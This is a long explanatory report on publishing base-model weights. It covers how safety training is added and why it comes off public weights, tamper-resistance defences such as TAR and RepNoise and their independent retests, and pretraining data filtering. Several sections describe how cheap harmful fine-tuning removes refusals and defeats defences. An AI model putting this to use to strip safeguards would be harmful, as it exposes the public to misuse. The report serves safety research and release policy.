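# Releasing Base Language Models: Safeguards, and Whether to Align Before or After the Weights Are Public

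## What a base model is and what open release makes permanent

A base model is a large language model that has finished pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, and its developer has not yet trained it to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Most people never use one directly, because everyday chatbots and coding agents are base models that have had much more training. Some developers publish the base model itself as files that anyone can download. The files contain what the model learned in pretraining but usually little of the tendency to refuse harmful requests that later training adds, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

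A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are also released. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset they choose.

### The stages of training

Pretraining starts with a large body of text and a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a run of tokens, the model predicts the next one, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. OpenEuroLLM, a European research consortium, has documented this process in unusual detail for Prelude 9B, a model of about nine billion parameters. Each training step covers 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 8.4 million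 tokens. The full run is 1,192,093 steps, or ten trillion tokens, on 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. Larger models are trained on more tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, according to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a third party's copy of the model card (the page describing a published model).

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. OpenEuroLLM's setup saves one every 2,400 steps, or roughly every 20 billion tokens. Multiplying a Prelude checkpoint's step number by 2,048 and then by 4,096 gives the number of tokens it was trained on, which is about 1.05 trillion for the checkpoint from step 124,800. Each checkpoint is a working model that a developer can publish.

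Midtraining is a short last part of pretraining, on selected or synthetic documents. Developers draw its boundaries differently. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* lists three phases of pretraining: 3.5 trillion tokens of diverse text, one trillion of higher quality with more mathematics and code, and half a trillion that include some instruction-style and reasoning data. A midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, then increases the amount of text the model can handle at once from 4,096 tokens to 131,072. DeepSeek used midtraining on its V4 models to add data on agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

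A model therefore counts as a base model until post-training begins, even if its training data included more than raw web pages. Luciole was trained on instruction-style text before pretraining ended, and the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, describes including examples of reasoning and tool use throughout training so that the model would adapt well later.

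Post-training makes the model follow instructions, reason, use tools and behave as its developer intends. DeepSeek post-trained V4.1-Flash in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that scored well. In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes answers and learns from how a "teacher" model rates them token by token. The Decoder reports that for the earlier V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist teachers in areas such as mathematics, code and instruction following, then trained a single student on all of them. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can undo it.

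### The same question to two models

OpenEuroLLM checks each Prelude checkpoint with unfinished sentences in 36 languages, including "The capital of France is..." and "Once upon a time...". *OELLM 9B 256K SFT*, shared by birgermoell, is an experimental checkpoint from the same family after a first round of instruction tuning. Its sample prompt is a question sent as a chat message, "What is the capital of France?"

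If someone asks "What is the capital of France?", an instruction-tuned model should reply that it is Paris and stop. A base model predicts how the text continues, so it might treat the question as the start of a geography quiz and add "What is the capital of Spain? What is the capital of Italy?" It might also produce the next post in a travel forum, or answer the question. (These responses are made up for illustration.) If the prompt is instead the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", the base model will very probably supply "Paris". The fact was already in the weights, and instruction tuning mostly changed which prompts elicit it.

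Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples before the question, so that the natural continuation is another solution. With eight such examples, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 93.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Awkward answers are therefore poor evidence that a base model lacks an ability, and weak protection against someone who wants to use that ability.

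But post-training also adds ability. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 reuses the base models of MiMo V2.5, with far more computing spent on reinforcement learning, and that by October 2026 its Pro version was the top open model in the ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A base model's abilities on the day of release are a minimum, which a company with Xiaomi's resources can raise a lot and most downloaders much less.

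### What a model is disposed to do and what it can do

"Making a model safe" can mean aligning it or controlling its capabilities. Alignment is training meant to make a model act on intended values and rules, while capability control limits what the model knows or can do, whatever it is disposed to do. For example, an aligned model may know how to make a pathogen more lethal but decline to explain it, whereas a model that never learned the subject doesn't need to be disposed to decline.

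Developers commonly pursue alignment and capability control in the same post-training run, but Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for treating them as separate goals. They say alignment depends on context, since a request that is proper in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as teaching material. Capability control is supposed to set limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying to get round them. Siddiqui and colleagues also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance a model loses in safety work, and point to models that refuse harmless requests. That is a conjecture, because the two kinds of training are so entangled that nobody has cleanly separated their effects on performance.

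Siddiqui and colleagues' distinction between suppressing a capability and removing it is more useful for open release. Refusal training and training on human preferences mostly suppress a capability, so the knowledge stays in the weights and a determined user can bring it out. Keeping material out of the training data and unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, both aim to remove it. But several studies they cite found that traces of unlearned knowledge later re-emerged, and a model trained on filtered data may still work out harmful information from harmless sources.

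The available controls fall into three layers: the training data, the training of the weights, and the system around the deployed model, such as input and output filters. Publishing the weights removes the third layer. Publishing a base model also removes most of the second, because developers generally apply those controls after pretraining. That leaves the data and anything else the developer built in before post-training.

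### What a developer gives up by publishing

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe what changes when a model's weights are public. A company that keeps its model on its own servers normally offers it through an API, a connection through which other programs send requests. Because every request passes through its servers, the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off people who break its rules. It cannot do any of this when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine.

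A developer can release a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think such tools are valuable to release. The filter helps a hospital or school that wants it, but any user who has the model can easily switch it off. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that a filter on the developer's own website does not necessarily apply to copies run elsewhere.

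The developer also loses the power to patch or recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which dealt with the problem for everyone at once because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users need not adopt it. It can also take the files down, which makes the model much harder to get, but saved copies still work and their owners can share them.

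Developers also build other models from a base model, so whatever is in it can carry over into other products. The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-supported academic project that tracks how open AI models are, lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base for DeepSeek's own R1 and for Cogito, a model from another company. Casper and colleagues observe that such chains of modification often cross several jurisdictions. Any developer in the chain can introduce harmful behaviour, and it becomes hard to establish who is accountable for a harm or how widely a model has spread.

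None of this is in itself a case against open weights. They are useful because anyone can run and alter the model without asking, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Permanence also benefits researchers, because no company can withdraw the model they are studying.

### Open weights, full openness and who publishes a base

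"Open" releases vary in how much they make public. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, reports that most leading models are either closed or only partially open, with public weights but little information about their training. The EuroLLM team published its base and instruction-tuned models along with its multilingual web pretraining data, instruction datasets, and training and evaluation code. An open-weight release only lets outsiders test the model, while a fully open release like this one also lets them see what it learned from. If a developer reports that it filtered dangerous material out of the corpus, outsiders with the data can check. With enough computing power, they can also follow the published recipe to retrain the model with that material included.

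Three releases from the second half of 2026 illustrate current practice. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, published base versions of two Ling-3.0 models on 20 August after a developer asked for a base model on Hugging Face, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). The developer argued that researchers on small budgets needed a model they could still shape. The smaller model has 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token, and the larger has 124 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active. Ant released three checkpoints of each: one after pretraining, one after midtraining, and a final base made by taking a weighted average of several checkpoints. The averaging replaces the usual last stretch of training, in which adjustments to the weights gradually shrink. Because Ant trained both models by the same recipe,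 developers can test ideas on the smaller one first, at lower cost. Ant advises against offering any of the checkpoints to the public as a chat service without post-training, or using them where safety is critical without further alignment and evaluation, but this advice does not bind people who download them.

IFM followed on 3 September with K2 Horizon, six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses the institute, called them the largest fully open release in history, with weights, code, training data and methodology. A Reuters report on CNA also listed intermediate checkpoints. MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* describes the 7B model's intermediate checkpoints as released, but the card for *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* offered only the final checkpoint, with the other checkpoints, the data and the training code to come. The announcement presents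 six finished models and no separate base, so a developer who wants a K2 Horizon model from before post-training would have to look among the intermediate checkpoints.

Prelude 9B, which OpenEuroLLM released on 2 December under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, is the plainest example of a base model release because it came out without a post-trained version, which was to follow within weeks. The consortium said in a statement quoted in Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* that the model has no refusal behaviour or conversational ability, and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further tuning and safeguards. OpenEuroLLM had been publishing checkpoints since the summer, during training. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes code, logs and the data for the main phase,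 but the data for the final phase of about two trillion tokens was still in preparation. Researchers can therefore compare the model before and after the final phase, but cannot yet reproduce that phase.

The leading open-weight developers release base models less consistently. DeepSeek listed a base checkpoint, V4-Flash-Base, among its V4 downloads in April 2026. The model card for V4.1-Flash, released in September, gives test scores for a V4.1-Flash-Base but no link to download it. DeepSeek clearly has this checkpoint, but the card is not evidence that the company has published it.

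For the others, the best single record is the European Open Source AI Index, in its version of 27 August 2026. It names the base model behind each system, but this does not prove that the base is available to download. More than a dozen of its entries read "unspecified", "unknown" or "undisclosed". Several are also out of date. The index covers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5, while DeepSeek was already comparing V4.1-Flash with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that Alibaba unveiled Qwen4-Max in November.

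| Developer | Model | Base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0 tiny and flash | Published, with pretraining and midtraining checkpoints |
| OpenEuroLLM | Prelude 9B | Published; post-trained version to follow |
| IFM | K2 Horizon | No separate base announced; intermediate checkpoints out for the 7B model, promised for the 36B |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | Published |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Scored in the model card, with no download link |
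| Google | Gemma 3 | Index names a pretrained version, Gemma-3-27B-PT |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5 | Index names only GLM-5 itself |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | Index: unspecified |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Index: unspecified |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Index: unspecified |
| Thinking Machines | None listed | No entry in the index |

The lower half of the table does not establish whether Google, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI or Thinking Machines publishes a base checkpoint of its newest model. The evidence in the upper half is firmer, and it shows no common rule. Ant published three stages of each model because a user asked. DeepSeek offered a base model for V4-Flash but did not link one from its successor's model card. Developers have reasons both to publish base models and to withhold them, and few explain their choice at release.

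Once a developer publishes a base model's weights, it cannot change the copies people have already taken. Before release, it must therefore decide what it needs to settle itself and how much it can responsibly leave to those who build on the model. Some of them will add safeguards, but others will have no interest in doing so.

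## Safety training after pretraining, and why it comes off public weights

Refusal training is the safeguard developers most often add after pretraining. It works well on a copy that nobody modifies, but once the weights are public, a small amount of further training removes most of its effect. This can happen even when the person doing the training means no harm. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that last longer. How much a developer gains by publishing a safety-trained model instead of a base model depends on their progress.

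### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write example conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

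Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

θ stands for the existing weights, s for the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), u for the user's message and a for the reply the developer wants. The sum runs over all the examples and shrinks as the model gives the wanted replies a higher probability. This is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

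Preference training usually follows. Someone compares two replies to the same request, such as a polite refusal and a set of instructions, and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without using a reward model. Meta used supervised examples and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data to make Llama-2-7b-Chat, the subject of many of the studies below.

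Supervised and preference training both act on what a model writes. A refusal earns the same credit whether or not the model could have answered the question, so the training doesn't push the model to lose that ability. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, cite earlier studies that found safety mechanisms in a small proportion of a model's weights, with the harmful capabilities still present. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict whether an input is harmful. They collected activations for 15,000 examples from a safety-trained model, before and after fine-tuning it on harmful material, and the probe was no more accurate after the fine-tuning. They concluded that harmful fine-tuning had taught the model nothing new about harmfulness and had only put existing information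 to use.

The probe only partly supports this, because it measures whether a model can tell harmful text from harmless text, not whether it knows how to carry out a harmful task. But the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the research on refusal. It describes current safety fine-tuning as resting on small, localised structures instead of a deep reorganisation of the model, and attributes the efficiency of harmful fine-tuning to this.

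### How little further training undoes it

In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens the safety training of Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of Llama's responses and 1.8% of GPT-3.5's received a 5. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the rates were 50.0% and 88.8%, and after 100 examples they were 80.0% and 91.8%. The ten-example run took only five updates to the weights for Llama and cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5.

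None of the 330 test instructions appeared in the fine-tuning data. Ten examples cannot have taught the models how to answer hundreds of unrelated requests, so their answers must have come mostly from knowledge they already had. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy paper that reviews this literature, another team undid the safety training of a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, with less than $200 of computing.

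Newer models fare no better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method and kept the most harmful result, provided the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that tampering has made compliant but useless. Without it, one kind of tampering cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%. With it, every model still reached at least 0.74 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful a response is to someone making a harmful request. In smaller trials on larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These models are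 still far smaller than the biggest open models of 2026, but the results give no sign that larger models resist tampering better.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions after tampering. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions ended up somewhat safer. Averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base model 0.84, where lower is safer. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions ended up less safe, because they refused about as often as the tampered base models but wrote better answers to harmful requests. A developer that publishes only the post-trained version therefore cannot assume that it has made misuse harder, and may have given misusers a more capable starting point.

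### Losing safety by accident

Most people who fine-tune an open model want it to do something ordinary, such as answer customers' questions or summarise legal documents. Qi and colleagues tested how this kind of fine-tuning affects safety, using Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of general instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, and one pass through Dolly raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt.) GPT-3.5 went from 5.5% to 31.8% on Alpaca. The Llama results used Meta's recommended settings, and other settings generally increased harmfulness more.

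They suggest two explanations. A neural network trained on something new tends to forget some of what it learned before, and data that rewards helpfulness may pull against training that rewards caution. The damage was uneven, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weak points, so a developer that checks only a few other categories could miss it. They give the example of a school that fine-tunes an aligned model as a tutor and trusts the original safety training without testing the result.

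Not all harmless training has this effect. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on five narrow tasks, such as turning structured data into sentences, and found no rise in harmful answers. But the model became more vulnerable to later harmful fine-tuning, which raised its harmfulness score to between 0.55 and 0.75, compared with 0.47 without the harmless training. Harmless training can therefore weaken a model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning without an ordinary safety test detecting it.

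A developer can recover part of the lost safety by mixing refusals into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. Doubling the number to 1,000 gave no further improvement, and the rate remained well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

### Tamper-resistant training

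*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known attempt to make safeguards last. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model and corrects it each time so that the same kind of attack gains less. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude anyone who can afford a large share of the cost of pretraining, since that person could train a model without safeguards.

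TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues used unlearning. The developer collects a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well. Training then pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set towards random values and tries to hold its performance on the retain set steady. This alone comes off easily, so a second stage hardens it with two nested loops:

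1. In the inner loop, the software takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how much the attacked copy has recovered, using a score called the tamper-resistance loss.
3. In the outer loop, it works out what change would have made the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original model. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every step of the attack, so the method uses an approximation that treats the whole attack as a fixed shift in the weights.
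4. The same update includes a second term that keeps the model's performance and internal representations on the retain set close to what they were.
5. The software discards the attacked copies and starts again from the corrected model. The weapons-knowledge experiments ran for 750 rounds.

The whole objective is to minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, L_retain measures damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λ values set how much weight each concern gets. In most of the weapons-knowledge experiments λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

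The choice of L_TR matters a lot. The researchers got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, than by maximizing the attacker's prediction error. When they maximized the error, the model learned to make it rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. With the entropy reward, entropy eventually stayed high across all 64 steps.

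Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and after 26 fine-tuning attacks it averaged 35.2%. A model treated with RMU, an earlier unlearning method, scored 31.2% before the attacks but averaged 64.9% after them. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful prompts succeeded on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a model that has to compete with others.

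### Representation noising and unlearning

Rosati and colleagues designed representation noising, or RepNoise, to remove harmful information from every layer of the model. Its training objective has three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The first term is the model's error on harmless text, which training keeps low. The middle term measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise, and training shrinks that distance. The last term is the model's error on harmful text, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. Without the noise term, the method mostly changed the last layers and failed against stronger attacks, whereas adding it spread the changes through the whole network. This depth seems to be essential, because the protection disappeared when the researchers kept the earliest layers fixed during the defence.

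Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. In the largest runs, the undefended model's score on a harmfulness classifier rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's rose to no more than 0.13. Giving the undefended model refusal training on 10,000 more examples before the attack did not make it more resistant, and its score rose to about 0.75. With RepNoise, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks as well as before. But they reported that a more thorough search for attacks could defeat RepNoise, as could harmful data unlike what the defence had trained on, which an attacker is free to choose.

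Unlearning on its own has a weak record. Casper and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning has consistently undone standard unlearning and safety fine-tuning methods within dozens of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, still lists making models reliably unlearn dangerous capabilities as a priority.

### What independent tests found

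Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published RepNoise and TAR models, mostly using the kinds of attack the developers had claimed the models could withstand. They also looked at how much small differences in the test changed the result.

The original RepNoise test always presented its fine-tuning data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most harmful run produced a model almost as bad as one with no defence. They also repeated three attacks from the original TAR study, which had reported that two failed completely and the third recovered about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Over five runs each, all three attacks exceeded 60% at least once, close to the undefended model. The developers' figures fell within the range of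 these results, so they were genuine, but a single run made the defences look much stronger than they were, because an attacker can try more than once.

Replacing the developers' fine-tuning software with a widely used standard version made the attacks more consistent, as did a small change in the training settings. The question format also mattered. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, about what guessing would give. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% with no further training, which showed that it still had knowledge the standard test had missed.

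The developers then released a corrected TAR model without this weakness, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The damage reached well beyond biology, as these results show:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same model with corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School-level maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
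| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench, lower is safer) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HEx-PHI, lower is safer) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The last two rows are particularly awkward for a safety method, because the model seems to have lost some of its ordinary refusals while learning to withhold weapons knowledge. The cause is probably the same forgetting that occurs in harmless fine-tuning.

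Hossain and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in 2026. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by 0.12, but even before tampering the model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

Casper and colleagues combine such results and estimate that outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most around several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, though defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The resistance claimed for TAR also fell, from 5,000 steps in one version of the paper, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, to hundreds in another.

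### Whether the 2026 methods last longer

Developers have proposed many more defences since TAR and RepNoise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences and sorts them by their effect on the attacker. Some, including TAR and RepNoise, are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to make its general abilities collapse, leaving the attacker with a harmful but useless model. All fifteen share a weakness because the developer has to prepare for a particular attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated run, and the attacker can then keep training.

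To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran the same harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 steps, at three levels of intensity. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. The average rise in StrongREJECT score was 0.372, and in most runs the rise came within the first third of training. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

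The one exception was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B's score at or below 0.069 throughout the attack, resisting for more than several hundred steps. But the defended Zephyr started with 42.5% accuracy on general ability tests, against 66.4% for the original. VAA also did not resist as well on the other three models. On Qwen3-8B it partly failed, and the attack also cut the model's accuracy from 45.5% to 25.5%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not test TAR or RepNoise.

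Hossain and colleagues tested a partly different set of seven defences on three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two post-trained models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10% and still did not prevent most of the harm. The seventh, TAR, made a small difference on one model and none on the other two.

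The 2026 evidence therefore leaves Casper and colleagues' figure roughly unchanged, although one unreplicated result exceeds it. Measurement is improving, and a new benchmark, *TamperTest*, tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. But *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may also be able to get round its safeguards without changing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of technical protections for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

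Several hundred steps is a small obstacle. OpenEuroLLM's pretraining run for Prelude 9B took nearly 1.2 million, each on far more text. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although it is unclear how hard it is for an attacker to get suitable training data. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, others need no skill or money to use it. A safeguard that only makes removal harder therefore has to deter the most capable person who wants it gone, because everyone else can use that person's copy.

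Some researchers look for more durable safeguards earlier in training. Casper and colleagues cite models that resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning after their developers had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, although *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes how much of that resistance comes from the filtering. Casper and colleagues also suggest that tamper-resistance training might work better if it ran for much longer or during pretraining, which would mean deciding on it before a base model exists.

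### What safety training still does

Safety training is still useful. Qi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a determined adversary removing a safeguard and an average user ending up with an unsafe model by accident. With current methods, a determined adversary can remove the safeguard, but safety training does help the average user. Someone who uses an unmodified copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat, or an app built on one, gets a model that gave the worst-rated kind of answer to one harmful request in 300.

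Before any tampering, Hossain and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which lacked strong safety training, a harmfulness score of 0.64 and the base model 0.31. The base model probably scored lower because it followed instructions too poorly to give useful answers. Teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it more helpful with harmful requests, unless the developer teaches it to refuse them.

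Defences that fail against determined attackers may still reduce accidents. Hossain and colleagues repeated some of their tests with at most 64 steps of fine-tuning on data that was 2% harmful, which is closer to what a careless developer would do than a committed attacker. Booster, a defence that trains a model to gain less from a simulated harmful step, cut Qwen3-8B's score after fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had tuned it for this test. With Booster, the Llama-3-8B base model still scored 0.41. Under full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor the version of TAR they also tested brought any model's score below 0.82.

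Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim no more than this kind of evidence supports, and they compare such claims to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it covers no longer than that. A model card could likewise state which modifications the developer tested, for how many steps, and how much ability the model lost. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data, has to run the safety tests again, because the published scores were measured before that change.

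## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights during pretraining

The safeguards in the previous section try to stop people from using harmful knowledge that a model already has. A developer can also keep the model from learning that knowledge. One method, data filtering, removes hazardous text from the training corpus. Another steers what the model learns from such text into parts of the network that the developer deletes before release. Both methods work during pretraining, so a base model released without refusal training still has the protection. But the developer has to choose which subjects to target and set up the filter before training starts, and correcting a mistake may require retraining the model.

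Developers of biological models already filter hazardous data out of pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Training data for language models is harder to filter, because a general web corpus mixes hazardous passages with everything else.

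### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons in enough detail for others to copy. The researchers come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models; and the University of Oxford. They measured this knowledge with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. The questions cover laboratory techniques and biological processes that are harmless in themselves, as a proxy for knowledge that people don't want to include in a public test.

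The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads 24,453 documents from WMDP's biology "forget set" and lists their key terms.
2. Software searches every training document for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus with no further check, and about 91.6% of documents pass at this point. The search is a plain text lookup, so it runs on ordinary processors.
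3. The remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that a document is hazardous. Advice to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens contains a blocked word, but it gets a low probability and stays.
4. The team removes documents above a chosen threshold and trains on the rest, repeating a little of it so that the total amount of training doesn't change.

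The classifier used about 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion of web text followed by 50 billion of midtraining data that contained more specialist material. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the keyword list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the midtraining data. The "weak filter" model had the same filtered main corpus, but the classifier reviewed its midtraining data and removed 4.96% of the documents. The keyword list therefore did most of the filtering for both models.

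The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on a fill-in version of the WMDP questions, which does not list the possible answers. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they relate to the target subject. The team found no overall loss in abilities outside biology, such as general knowledge and everyday physical reasoning. That result is little evidence of how useful the models would be to a vaccine researcher, whose subject overlaps with the one the filter removes.

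### How much further training it withstands

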